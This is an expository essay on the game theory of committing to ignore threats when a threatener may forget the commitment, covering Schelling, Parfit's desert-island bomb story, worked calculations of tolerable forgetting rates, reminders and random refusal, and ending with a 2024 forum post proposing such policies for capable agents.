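# Committing to ignore threats when the threatener may forget the commitment

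## Threats, commitments and what each side knows

A threat gives its target a reason to do something he would not otherwise do. If someone refuses to give in to any threat, whatever the consequences for him, others have nothing to gain by threatening him, provided they know about this policy. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, such a policy is one kind of commitment, a step that fixes in advance what a person will do, even if he would later prefer to do something else. The commitment protects him only if the threatener knows about it and takes it into account when deciding whether to threaten. If the threatener forgets it, he may threaten anyway. The target then refuses, and both suffer a harm that neither wanted.

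The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) raised the problem in *Reasons and Persons* with a story about two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and briefly forgets something. Most of the ideas behind the story are older. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), had already explained why a person can gain by giving up his freedom to choose, and what can go wrong when the other side does not know he has given it up.

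### Threats, warnings and bluffs

Suppose one person says he will do X unless another does Y. Parfit calls this a threat if doing X would be worse for both of them, and a warning if it would be worse only for the other person. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, draws nearly the same distinction with the example of a trespasser. A landowner who says he will call the police gives a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he makes a threat, because he would much rather not shoot.

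The difference between a threat and a warning matters for a policy of ignoring threats, because someone who gives a warning has his own reason to act, and a reputation for stubbornness does not remove it. The economists Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied demands for money backed by either. If the person demanding money would benefit from carrying out the act, and the encounter has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the other party acts. With no last round, the victim may instead go on paying indefinitely, and the prospect of further payments keeps the other party from acting.

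A bluff is a threat that the speaker will drop if the target refuses. The target loses nothing by refusing a bluff, so the hard cases all involve someone who will carry out the threat. Parfit calls a person who always carries out his threats, even at a loss to himself, a threat-fulfiller. Such a person otherwise acts in his own interest, so he does not make a threat if he expects that making it will leave him worse off. The target can therefore deter him, but only before he makes the threat.

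### The game and its solution

The simplest version has three moves. The threatener first decides whether to threaten. If he does, the target complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it. When the target complies, the target loses c and the threatener gains g. When the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses h and the threatener loses k. All four quantities are positive, and h is larger than c, since otherwise the target would always refuse.

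| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target complies | +g | −c |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener lets it drop | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −k | −h |

The way to solve a game like this is to work back from the last move. After a refusal, the threatener loses k if he carries out the threat and nothing if he doesn't, so he won't carry it out. The target foresees this and refuses, and the threatener in turn foresees that his threat will get him nothing. The threat is not credible, meaning that the target has no good reason to believe the threatener will carry it out. This argument doesn't depend on the size of k or h. A threat to blow up a city fails for the same reason as a threat to break a window, if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off and nothing obliges him to do it. Shavell and Spier reach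 the same conclusion for extortion, finding that a threat cannot extract money if carrying it out would hurt the threatener and he has no binding commitment to do so.

But people do sometimes carry out costly threats, and one explanation is anger. In *Credible Threats*, a working draft, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) use a game in which the first player can share, which gives him $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gives him $17 and the second player $3. After a grab, the second player can accept his $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If he cares only about money, he accepts, so the first player grabs. In their model, a player who gets less than he expected also wants to hurt whoever caused it. If the second player expected $13, a grab leaves him $10 short. Accepting is then worth 3 − (θ × 10 × 17) to him, where θ measures how strongly he feels this anger, and punishing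 is worth 0. He therefore does better to punish if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018.

A spoken threat can help to create an expectation that makes the speaker angry enough to carry out the threat. Dufwenberg and colleagues report that, in an experiment with games of this form, threats changed what participants expected, made costly punishment more frequent and deterred grabbing. The two definitions of a threat can also differ slightly when the speaker is angry. An angry man who would rather take revenge than keep his $3 still makes a threat by Parfit's definition if revenge leaves him worse off. Schelling's definition depends on what the man would prefer to do, so by that definition he is closer to giving a warning.

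The more general way to make a threat credible is for the threatener to bind himself to carry it out if the target refuses. The target must then choose between losing c by complying and losing h by refusing, so he complies. The threatener gains g without losing k.

### How each side can bind itself

Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", a sentence he was still quoting decades later. By his own account, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

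Schelling's best-known illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller understands this, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price. He gains by making some of his own options worse. Schelling points out that the device is fragile, since the seller might find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet.

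A threatener can use similar devices. He can stake his reputation on following through, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on it. His threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt him as much as the target, or more. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a man who threatens to blow his brains out all over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether he gets the toast depends on whether the other person believes he has left himself no choice, just as it would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs.

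The target also has devices for deterring threats, and Schelling's examples of these are more everyday. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock system, so threatening him is pointless. Yale did not let its instructors change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected the instructors from students. A mandatory secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, so nobody can profit by threatening him over his vote. Parfit's threat-ignorer relies for protection on a disposition to refuse to comply with threats, even at a loss to himself. Against such a target, a threatener in the game above who will carry out his threats gets 0 if he keeps quiet and −k if he speaks, so he keeps quiet.

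That holds if he is certain of a refusal. Suppose instead that he puts the chance of a refusal at q. If he is bound to carry out his threat, he gains g with probability 1 − q and loses k with probability q, so the threat is worth making only if q is below g / (g + k). If the gain is 1 and the loss 1,000, he will be deterred if he thinks the chance of refusal is even about one in a thousand. If the loss is only 0.1, he will go ahead unless he thinks the chance is more than about 91%. A commitment to ignore threats is therefore a strong deterrent against people who would lose a lot by carrying out a threat, and a much weaker one against people who would lose little.

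Each of these devices works only if the other side knows about it. Schelling calls the buyer's commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. Words alone may not be enough, since a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so. A disposition is harder to show than a gun, and Parfit mostly avoids this difficulty by making his characters transparent, so that each can read the other's dispositions perfectly. In a later example, from *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), a householder facing a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber watches him take it and knows what it does, so he knows that threats are now useless.

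The target has to show his obstinacy before the threatener commits himself. After that, obstinacy can only bring about the threatened harm. Schelling thought that real obstinacy might protect a target better than feigned obstinacy because it is more convincing. He added that if it fails to convince the threatener and he commits himself, both sides lose.

### What a lapse of memory costs

Forgetting produces that outcome even after the target has convinced the threatener. Let f be the chance, in any one encounter, that the threatener forgets the commitment and threatens as if he were dealing with an ordinary person. A target who complies with threats faces one every time and loses c. A threat-ignorer faces a threat only when the threatener forgets, but he then refuses and loses h, so his expected loss is f times h. Ignoring threats is the better policy when

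f × h < c, or equivalently f < c / h.

If the target loses 1 by complying and the threatened harm is 1,000, ignoring threats is better than complying only if f, the rate at which the threatener forgets the commitment, is below 0.1%. If he forgets once in 2,000 encounters, the target's expected loss from ignoring threats is 0.5, half the loss from complying. If he forgets once in 100, the expected loss is 10, ten times the loss from complying. For a harm of only 10, ignoring threats is better at any rate of forgetting below 10%.

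We should expect threatened harms to be large. A threatener does not have to carry out a threat that succeeds, and Schelling observes that for this reason no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. Someone who wants a trivial thing may therefore threaten something enormous, and the larger h is relative to c, the lower the rate of forgetting that the target can tolerate. Parfit judges that becoming a threat-ignorer on his island carries a small risk and an almost certain, very great benefit. He gives no figures, but the rule shows how small the risk has to be.

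The rule rests on several assumptions, some of which are easy to relax. If the threatener carries out only half of the threats he makes after forgetting, the expected loss halves and the target can tolerate twice as much forgetting. If a compliant target would face a threat in only one encounter out of ten, he loses c/10 on average by complying, and the tolerable rate of forgetting falls to a tenth of its previous value. The rule also assumes that the threatener never threatens while he remembers, that the target always refuses and loses nothing by acquiring the disposition, and that an even chance of losing 2 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. It considers a single encounter in isolation. If h is death, its value must include everything the target would have enjoyed had he lived.

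### Four ways of not knowing

The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the threatener's mistake, but what the target can do about it is not.

The threatener may never have learned of the commitment. Schelling describes two people who bargain by letter, each bound by his offer from the moment he signs it. If both sign before receiving the other's letter, they can end up with incompatible commitments even though neither was careless. Publicizing commitments earlier or more widely would reduce this danger.

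The threatener may instead have looked for evidence of the commitment and misread it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in what the second player observes can eliminate the advantage of committing first. In this case the target needs to send a clearer signal, and sending the same unclear one to more people will not help.

A threatener may forget a commitment even after the target gave good evidence of it and the threatener understood and believed that evidence, perhaps for years. The commitment then has no effect on the threatener's decision. A reminder would help, but the target may not know that one is needed until he hears the threat. Forgetting is also a poor tactic for the threatener because, as Schelling remarks, nobody can persuasively commit himself to forget something.

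People can, however, deliberately avoid finding out. Schelling's motorist avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic and takes a right of way that is not his, and the policeman thinks him stupid instead of ticketing him for disobedience. A threatener does much the same if he makes himself unreachable before the target can announce a commitment. He then has some control over f, so it is no longer a fixed chance. His ignorance helps him only if the target gives in on seeing that the message never got through. A target who refuses regardless removes the motive for avoiding the message, but still suffers the full harm whenever the threatener really doesn't know about the commitment.

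## Parfit's island and the threatener who forgets

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tells the island story in two parts. In "My Slavery", one man uses a bomb to make another his slave. In "How I End My Slavery", the slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, but dies because his former master forgets that he has become one. Parfit wanted a case in which it is rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it, and most of the details are there to rule out easier solutions.

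### Slavery and escape

At the start both men are transparent. Neither can deceive anyone, because a blush or his tone of voice would give him away. Both are also, in Parfit's phrase, never self-denying, which means that neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. They need not be selfish, since they can act out of love or habit within that limit.

One of them then makes himself a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to explode it. Before he changed himself, the threat would have been useless, because he would not have carried out an explosion that would kill him too, and he could not have bluffed. Now the target knows that refusing means death, and because he is still never self-denying, he gives in every time. The threatener knows that he will. The threatener only has to leave him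 a life worth living, since below that point the target would lose nothing by refusing.

Killing the threatener would not help, because the bomb explodes automatically unless he regularly dials a secret number. His transparency does not reveal the number either, since a man who cannot lie can still refuse to answer. The target can therefore improve his situation only by changing himself.

The target makes himself a threat-ignorer. The threatener sees the change and believes it is real, because the target could not fake it. Another threat would now lead only to the threatener's own death, so he stops making them, and the target is free. Parfit remarks that the threatener foolishly failed to threaten in advance that he would ignore any such change. Doing so might have kept the target a slave.

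Parfit also supposes that the target cannot become a threat-ignorer, or convince anyone that he is one, unless he believes that ignoring threats is always rational. Because it is difficult to acquire a belief for its usefulness, Parfit suggests hypnosis. He adds that the hypnotist would have to make the person forget the treatment, since nobody can keep a belief while remembering that he paid to have it. After this, the target would not know why he was so sure that he should ignore threats, and would have no obvious reason to reconsider when his circumstances changed.

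### The coconut

The target has just picked a coconut. The threatener wants it and, briefly forgetting that threats no longer work, makes his usual threat. The target knows that if he refuses, the threatener will certainly kill them both. He refuses anyway, because he now believes that refusing is rational, and the threatener sets off the bomb.

The threatener need only forget the commitment while he makes the threat. He may remember everything afterwards, but as a threat-fulfiller he will still carry out the threat. It is quite possible that neither man is mistaken about anything when the bomb goes off. The target therefore cannot save himself by reminding the threatener of the commitment.

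Such a lapse is possible even when the target is transparent, because the threatener may not be paying attention even if the target cannot mislead them.

The lapse has to be almost complete while it lasts, though. If the coconut is worth 0.1 to the threatener and his life is worth 1,000, then by the earlier formula, g / (g + k), he expects to gain by threatening only if he puts the chance of a refusal below about one in ten thousand. Even a vague feeling that something had changed on the island should have stopped him from making the threat. Such lapses may be very rare when the threatener's own life is at stake, and Parfit does describe the episode as bad luck. But this threatener has been making the same threat for a long time, and a man acting out of habit may not ask himself how likely a refusal is.

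If the target had handed over the coconut, the threatener would have seen that threats worked again, and the target might have gone back to being a slave. In his later essay on bombs and coconuts, Parfit concedes that death would hardly be a loss if slavery were the alternative. He therefore adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. The target will now soon be free if he gives up the coconut, which means that refusing puts a whole free life at risk for a coconut.

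### A world where nobody can deceive

On the island, the target faces only one threatener. In Appendix A of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks what would be best for each person in a whole world where everyone is transparent and, at first, never self-denying. A person could become trustworthy, a threat-fulfiller, or a threat-ignorer, and what he would gain from each change depends on how many other people have changed.

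Someone is trustworthy in Parfit's sense if he keeps his promises even when this will be worse for him. Parfit illustrates the benefit with a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The driver offers a passing stranger a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. If he never does what will be worse for him, he knows he would not pay once he was home. The stranger can see this in his face, so the driver spends the night in the desert. Trustworthiness is most useful when everyone else is trustworthy, because people can then make agreements that leave all of them better off.

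A threat-fulfiller gains at other people's expense and does best when nobody else ignores threats. A threat-ignorer gains only when there are threat-fulfillers, and gains most when everyone else is a threat-fulfiller. Even then, he only keeps what he would otherwise have lost to them, so ignoring threats can never make him better off than he was before anyone changed.

Parfit thinks that each person would probably do best to make all three changes. But if everyone did, threats would stop working, and anyone still disposed to fulfil them would run some risk of foolishly making one, so it might then be better to give up that disposition. But a person who gave up ignoring threats would be at the mercy of the few people willing to exploit him. Parfit therefore concludes that it is best for each person to be a trustworthy threat-ignorer. He also sees that although each person can gain by becoming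 a threat-fulfiller who also ignores threats, whatever the others do, everyone may end up worse off if everyone does this, because everyone then faces greater risks.

Parfit considers the risk to a threat-ignorer small. He describes it as the risk that somebody may occasionally do what he believes will be worse for himself. His appendix doesn't count the risk from the threatener on the island, who believes when he speaks that his threat will get him a coconut and do him no harm. The threatener is mistaken, but he isn't knowingly acting against his interests. So the explosion could happen even if everyone were perfectly transparent and never knowingly harmed himself, as long as memories were imperfect.

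Outside this imaginary world, people are partly opaque. Parfit points out that ignoring a threat would not prove that someone is a threat-ignorer if doing so harmed them only slightly. Someone who only wanted to look like a threat-ignorer would accept that harm too.

### How much forgetting the target can afford

Suppose, with figures that are not Parfit's, that life on the island is a long series of periods, each worth 1 to a slave, 10 to a free man and 0 to a dead man. Each period counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. Parfit holds that we should not care less about something merely because it will happen later, so it is best to read the 0.99 as a 1% chance, after each period, that the target dies of something unconnected with threats. Slavery is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

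To find the value V of being a free threat-ignorer, let f be the chance in each period that the threatener forgets. If he remembers, the target enjoys a period worth 10 and begins the next one in the same position. If he forgets, both die and the target gets nothing. So

V = (1 − f) × (10 + 0.99V), which gives V = 10(1 − f) / (1 − 0.99(1 − f)).

Freedom is worth 1,000 to the target if the threatener never forgets, and about 497 if he forgets in 1% of periods. At that rate, the target has a better than even chance of being killed by a lapse within 69 periods if nothing else kills him first, but he is still far better off than a slave. Slavery becomes the better choice only when f is above about 8.3%.

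Now suppose the threatener never wanted a slave and will only ever demand one coconut each period. If the target gives in, each period is worth 9.9 instead of 10, and his life is worth 990. Ignoring threats is now better only if f is below about 0.01%. At f = 1%, a target who commits to ignoring threats saves a coconut each period, but his life is worth 497 instead of 990.

The threatener, the bomb and the commitment are the same in both cases, but the target saves and risks different amounts by refusing. Against slavery, refusing saves him 9 in each period. At the break-even point his future is worth 100 whichever policy he follows, so he risks the present period, worth 10, plus 99 for the rest of his life. The most forgetting he can tolerate is therefore 9/109, or 8.3%, which is the c / h of the simple rule once h includes everything he would lose by dying. Against a demand for a coconut,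 he saves 0.1 and risks 990.1. He saves a ninetieth as much and risks about nine times as much, so he can tolerate only about an eight-hundredth as much forgetting.

| Value of a period if the target gives in | Saved by refusing | At stake | Highest tolerable chance of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (barely worth living) | 9.9 | 19.9 | 49.7% |
| 1 (slavery) | 9 | 109 | 8.3% |
| 5 (half of what he makes) | 5 | 505 | 0.99% |
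| 9.9 (one coconut) | 0.1 | 990.1 | 0.01% |

A forgetful threatener can discourage his victim from becoming a threat-ignorer by demanding less. If a master leaves his slave a life barely worth living, the slave does better to become a threat-ignorer, even if the master forgets things almost half the time. But if the master takes only half of what the slave produces and is known to forget in just over 1% of periods, the slave does better to stay as he is.

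If the target commits to refusing slavery but handing over coconuts, which might seem sensible, the threatener could try to exploit the exception for coconuts. With these figures, ninety coconut-sized demands in each period would take as much from the target as slavery does.

The answers also depend on how long the target expects to live. If his chance of dying from other causes is 0.1% per period instead of 1%, slavery is worth 1,000. Freedom with a 1% chance of forgetting is worth only about 901, so the commitment goes from nearly five times as good as slavery to slightly worse. With a longer life ahead, the target faces more occasions on which the threatener could forget, and he loses more if the threatener forgets. Parfit's claim that the risk is small compared with the benefit is therefore more likely to hold for someone with a short time left.

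The commitment is also safer with one threatener than with many. Suppose a hundred threat-fulfillers each have a bomb that could kill the target, and they forget independently. For the commitment to beat slavery at the original 1% rate of other deaths, the chance that at least one of them forgets in a given period must still be below 8.3%, so each can forget in no more than about 0.09% of periods. In Appendix A, the gain from ignoring threats is greatest when everyone else is a threat-fulfiller. But here each additional threat-fulfiller is another person who might forget, and the target has no more freedom to lose than he would with only one.

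### Fading memory and reminders

So far f has been the same in every period, which assumes the threatener is as likely to forget the commitment a day after the target announces it as ten years later. More likely, his memory fades over time. If the commitment works, he makes no threats, so he never hears a refusal that would remind him of it.

Suppose the threatener has a 0.1% chance of forgetting in the first period, 0.2% in the second, 0.3% in the third, and so on. His first lapse then comes after about 39 periods on average, rather than the thousand it would take if the chance stayed at 0.1%. At the outset, freedom is worth about 306. That is a third of what it would be worth if his memory didn't fade, but still three times as much as slavery, so the commitment is still worth making.

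The commitment stops being worth keeping after 82 periods, when the chance that the threatener forgets it in a given period passes 8.3%. From then on, the target would do better to go back to being a slave, if he could still change his disposition. He is unlikely to face that choice, because the threatener has only about a 3% chance of remembering that long. The danger grows during a long peace, though the peace may make the target think the commitment is safer than ever.

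If the target could survive the threatened harm, which is impossible on Parfit's island, each lapse would end in a refusal that both people remember, and this would renew the threatener's memory of the commitment. With the same rate of fading, he would forget about once every 39 periods, which is equivalent to a steady f of about 2.5%. Ignoring threats would then be the better policy as long as the harm was less than about 39 times the loss from complying.

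The target can do the same job more safely by reminding the threatener before he forgets. If each reminder brings the chance of forgetting back to 0.1% for the next period, after which it starts to climb again, freedom against slavery has these values:

| Reminders | Value if they are free | Value if each costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 306 | 306 |
| Every 10 periods | 649 | 643 |
| Every 2 periods | 870 | 827 |
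| Every period | 909 | 819 |

Even one reminder in every ten periods more than doubles the value of the commitment. If giving a reminder lowers the target's payoff by 1, a tenth of what a free period is worth, it is still worth giving one every second period. The loss should rarely be that large, since the target only has to repeat what he has already said. He could also put a written reminder next to the dial, where the threatener must regularly enter the secret number to stop the bomb from exploding.

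How much reminders would help depends on the kind of forgetting. They work well against a memory that fades over months, but less well for the man in Parfit's story, who forgets only for a moment and might do so an hour after reading the sign. The 0.1% chance of forgetting that remains after every reminder represents such lapses. It is small enough that freedom is worth nine times as much as slavery, but it is ten times what the target can tolerate if the threatener only wants coconuts. Reminders in every period would give the target a life worth 909 even if they were no burden to him, while handing the coconuts over would give him one worth 990. For the commitment to be worthwhile, reminders would have to bring the chance of a lapse below 0.01% and be very little burden. Refusing saves the target only 0.1 per period, so a reminder in every period that was as much of a burden as losing a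 coconut would use up the whole gain.

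## Refusing only sometimes, or only when the threatener remembers

The target dies on the island because he refuses every threat, even when he knows that refusing will kill him. A less rigid policy might keep most of the protection without getting him killed. In a note to his later essay on bombs and coconuts, Parfit considers a policy of ignoring threats except when the target believes that doing so would be disastrous. He also quotes a reply from the philosopher David Gauthier, whose theory of rationality the essay attacks. Gauthier says that the target could reasonably have believed that any qualification would make the disposition less valuable in advance.

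### An exception for disasters

Gauthier's reply is convincing about this exception. The only threat on the island is the bomb, and the bomb is always a disaster, so a target who makes an exception for disasters gives in every time and remains a slave. The exception would also do harm elsewhere. If a target refuses only when the threatened harm is below 100, a threatener who had planned to threaten 50 has a reason to threaten 100 or more instead, since he won't have to carry out the threat if it works. The exception is harmless only against people who can't threaten anything bigger, such as a neighbor who can break a window but has no bomb.

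In another note, Parfit imagines a person who loses his dispositions whenever they become disastrous. If this person were transparent, he would be no better protected, because a threatener would see that threatening a disaster would remove his obstinacy.

The rescue party in Parfit's revised story is different, because the threatener cannot summon it. Suppose the target's policy is to refuse all threats until the rescuers land and to give in after that. The threatener gains nothing before the rescuers land, and at most a few coconuts between then and when the boat leaves. An exception is safe if the threatener cannot cause or fake the circumstances it covers.

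Parfit also leaves exceptions out because of his dispute with Gauthier. If a threat-ignorer may make exceptions, so may a person who keeps promises. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational for people to keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, and he could not show this if the useful disposition allowed them to break a promise whenever they could do so secretly and profitably.

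### When the threatener has really forgotten

It looks more promising to refuse anyone who remembers the commitment and give in to anyone who has forgotten it. A threatener who remembers still has no reason to threaten, and one who has forgotten gets what he asks for without hurting anyone. The target's expected loss per encounter falls from f × h to f × c. If the threatener forgets once in a hundred encounters (f), the threatened harm is 1,000 (h) and the target loses 1 by complying (c), the expected loss falls from 10 to 0.01, compared with 1 for a target who always complied.

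A target who refuses only when the threatener remembers the commitment is vulnerable to threateners who pretend to forget. If he can never tell who is pretending, every threatener will claim to have forgotten and he will always give in, so he might as well have made no commitment.

If the target can sometimes tell when a threatener is pretending to have forgotten, and refuses the pretenders he catches, a threatener does not benefit on average from pretending when the chance of being caught is above g / (g + k), the threshold from the basic game. The target must also avoid mistaking a truly forgetful threatener for a pretender, because he would then refuse and suffer the whole harm.

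### Forgetting on purpose

Nobody on Parfit's island can pretend to have forgotten the commitment. But the target may use a hypnotist to acquire his new belief, and the threatener could have the same hypnotist erase his memory of the commitment. The threatener would then make his threats sincerely, and a target who makes an exception for threateners who have forgotten would give him a coconut each time.

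In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study deliberate forgetting by imagining a pill that a player can take in front of the others to erase chosen memories. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the seller values at $2,000. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each thinks the other may be too stubborn ever to move, so both waste time holding out until one concedes. But if the buyer takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting how long he has been bargaining, there is an equilibrium in which he always offers $4,000 and the seller accepts, because the seller cannot wear down someone who doesn't remember the delay. Similarly, a target's reputation for refusing has no effect on a threatener who has erased the memory of it.

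Targets can use the pill too. Schlegel and Sun describe a mafia that extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will think it reckless. If all the owners take the pill together while the mafia watches, a killing can no longer influence the next owner, so the mafia accepts low offers. An owner who takes it alone gains nothing, because the mafia would still kill him to scare the others.

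The exception therefore has to exclude threateners who chose to forget. When the threatener considers visiting the hypnotist, he still remembers the commitment. If the target gives in to everyone who has forgotten, he gains g by going. If the target gives in only to people who forgot by accident, he can foresee that he would make a threat, be refused and lose k, so he keeps his memory. The exception can still cover accidental forgetting, because the target's policy cannot influence whether that happens.

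In Schlegel and Sun's model, players remember taking the pill. A threatener who remembers erasing something about the target may guess what it was, and if his own life is at stake, even a faint suspicion should stop him. For the forgetting to help him, he must also forget that he chose it. Schlegel and Sun think that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, but that software could if it ran in sealed hardware that let outsiders check that it had deleted the information. That proof would also help a target show that the forgetting was deliberate.

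Carelessness is harder to deal with. A threatener might not decide to forget, but still take down the written reminder next to the dial or stop listening when the target repeats himself. If this raises his rate of forgetting from 0.1% to 1%, the threatener gains an extra 0.009 × g per encounter with a target who excuses forgetting. If the target stops excusing careless people, he may have to refuse most threateners who forget, which would bring back the disasters.

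A threatener can also send someone who never knew of the commitment. Schelling observes that a firm hiring a collecting agency makes itself unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas or threats. In another of his examples, a wife arguing by telephone about where to have dinner announces where she is going and hangs up. He also notes that adults avoid asking for permission they expect to be denied, because ignoring an explicit denial would be a more serious offense. These tactics work when the other side excuses ignorance, as a target does when it makes an exception for threateners who forget its commitment.

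The target might instead try to make himself unreachable, since a threat can't influence him if he never receives it. But Schelling points out that a threatener who doesn't know the target is unreachable may make the threat anyway and then have to carry it out. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to catch no one's eye and ignore all jeers, so that the crowd can see that no message is getting through. This approach still depends on the threatener remembering that the target is unreachable.

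### Refusing at random

A target who cannot judge other people's memories can refuse each threat at random, with a probability q just above the same threshold, g / (g + k). If the threatener's gain is 1 and his loss is 1,000, that threshold is about one in a thousand.

If the threatener forgets and threatens anyway, the target loses c with probability 1 − q and h with probability q. With c = 1, h = 1,000 and q = 0.001, his average loss is 0.999 + 1, or about 2. A target who always refused would lose 1,000. If the threatener forgets in 1% of encounters, the target loses an average of 0.02 per encounter by refusing randomly, compared with 10 by always refusing and 1 by always complying.

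The result holds for threats of other sizes too. If complying transfers c from the target to the threatener, and carrying out the threat hurts each of them by k, then a target that refuses at the threshold rate loses an average of 2ck / (c + k) to each threat from a threatener who has forgotten the commitment. This is less than 2c however large k is, so random refusal is better than always complying even if the threatener forgets almost half the time.

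On the island, suppose that the threatener values his own life at 1,000, gains whatever the target gives up, and forgets in 1% of periods. Refusing one demand for a coconut in ten thousand is enough to deter him. A demand for a period of slavery is worth 9 to him instead of 0.1, so the target must refuse about one in a hundred. Using the earlier values for freedom, slavery and a life without coconuts, the target's life is worth:

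| Policy | Against slavery | Against demands for a coconut |
|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 100 | 990 |
| Always refuse | 497 | 497 |
| Refuse at random, just often enough | 981 | 999.8 |
| Refuse unless the threatener has really forgotten | 991 | 999.9 |

Random refusal does nearly as well as an exception that requires perfect knowledge of the threatener's memory. It also works against a threatener who splits a large demand into small ones. If he makes ninety coconut-sized demands, each with a one in ten thousand chance of refusal, his total risk of being refused is about 0.9%, roughly the risk he would need to face for demanding the whole amount at once.

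Schelling did similar calculations for threateners in *The Strategy of Conflict*. His threatener gains 1 if the threat works and loses Y if he has to carry it out, and the threat fails with probability P for reasons outside his control, such as a message that did not get through. If he punishes defiance with probability π, his threat is worth 1 − P − PπY. He should therefore choose the smallest π that still deters, which is 1 / (1 + X) if the other person gains 1 by defying him safely and loses X if punished. With X and Y both 1,000 and a 1% chance of failure, threatening certain punishment is worth −9.01, while threatening a one in a thousand chance of it is worth 0.98. (The formulas are Schelling's, but the figures are not.)

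Schelling warns that the chance of failure may depend on π, since some people need a bigger risk to deter them. He thinks it is more reasonable to treat the two as independent if the threat fails because communication broke down. Forgetting is similar, although a policy of refusing one threat in a thousand might be easier to forget than a policy of always refusing. This difference would rarely change which policy is better. A lapse causes a loss of 2 under random refusal and 1,000 under constant refusal, so the threatener would have to forget random refusal about 500 times as often for it to be worse.

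### What random refusal requires

The threatener must know the odds but not the result of the draw. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows why with a simple game. The first player gets 1 if she cannot commit, 2 if she commits to her second option, and about 2.5 if she commits to choosing between both options with nearly even odds. If the other player sees the result of her draw before he moves, she can get at most 2.

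A target who made the draw before being threatened would be even worse off if the threatener saw the result, because in 999 cases out of a thousand the threatener would see that the target was going to comply, and would threaten him. Nobody on Parfit's island can hide what he knows, so the target there has to make the draw after hearing the threat.

A target can't easily prove his odds of refusing through his past responses. If he refuses one threat in a thousand at random, he has about a 90% chance of giving in to all of the first hundred, and he would then look just like someone who always complies. He would do better to show the threatener the device that randomly decides whether he refuses.

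The threatener must also take small chances seriously. If he treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusal as zero, he will threaten every time, and the target will lose about 2 per encounter on average, twice as much as by complying. The target can allow for this by refusing more often, such as one threat in a hundred. That raises its average loss from a forgetful threat to about 11, still far below 1,000, and also deters threateners who would lose only a tenth as much as the target supposed.

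The target can easily overestimate how much the threatener loses by carrying out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that people who carry out threats may become more feared or respected, and their later threats more credible, though it says the effects on their reputation are probably bad for them in most cases. If such gains reduce the threatener's loss from 1,000 to 10, the target must refuse about 9% of threats, and he loses about 92 when the threatener has forgotten the commitment. If the threatener's loss is only 0.1, the target must refuse about 91% of threats, and refusing at random is hardly better than always refusing.

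Bluffers are also a problem because they lose nothing when the target refuses, so only always refusing removes their reason to try. Nobody can bluff on the island, but elsewhere a target who gives in 99.9% of the time will attract bluffers. If he can't tell them from sincere threateners, he loses nearly 1 to each. Even if everyone he met was a bluffer, he would lose no more than by always complying, and less than the 10 he would lose by always refusing when sincere threateners forget once in a hundred encounters.

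Finally, the target must refuse when the draw requires it. He then faces the same choice as the man with the coconut, and he will want to draw again. If he would, a transparent threatener can see this in advance and the policy deters nobody. Random refusal makes the fatal situation much rarer, but a person or machine must still carry out the refusal when it arises.

### The 2024 post and the objections to it

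Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), on the forum LessWrong, recommends random refusal as a general policy. Samin has mainly AI systems and other very capable agents in mind, but his examples are simple games. In the first, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. If the responder thinks $5 is fair, Samin recommends accepting $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6, rather than rejecting every offer under $5. The proposer would keep $6 if the responder accepted, so he expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. For an offer of $1, the probability of accepting is slightly below 5/9.

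Samin took this solution from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI. Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that an unfair offer could be an honest mistake, so there is no reason to destroy everything the other person hoped to gain. The same reasoning applies to a threatener who has forgotten the commitment.

Samin's second example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. He takes 2 as the fair payoff for each. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, and a crash gives −100. Samin would swerve 97% of the time, which leaves the stubborn driver with an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the fair 2. The formula g / (g + k) gives nearly the same answer. Compared with the fair payoff, the stubborn driver gains 3 if Samin swerves and loses 102 if they crash, so Samin must refuse to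 swerve with a probability above 3/105, or about 2.9%.

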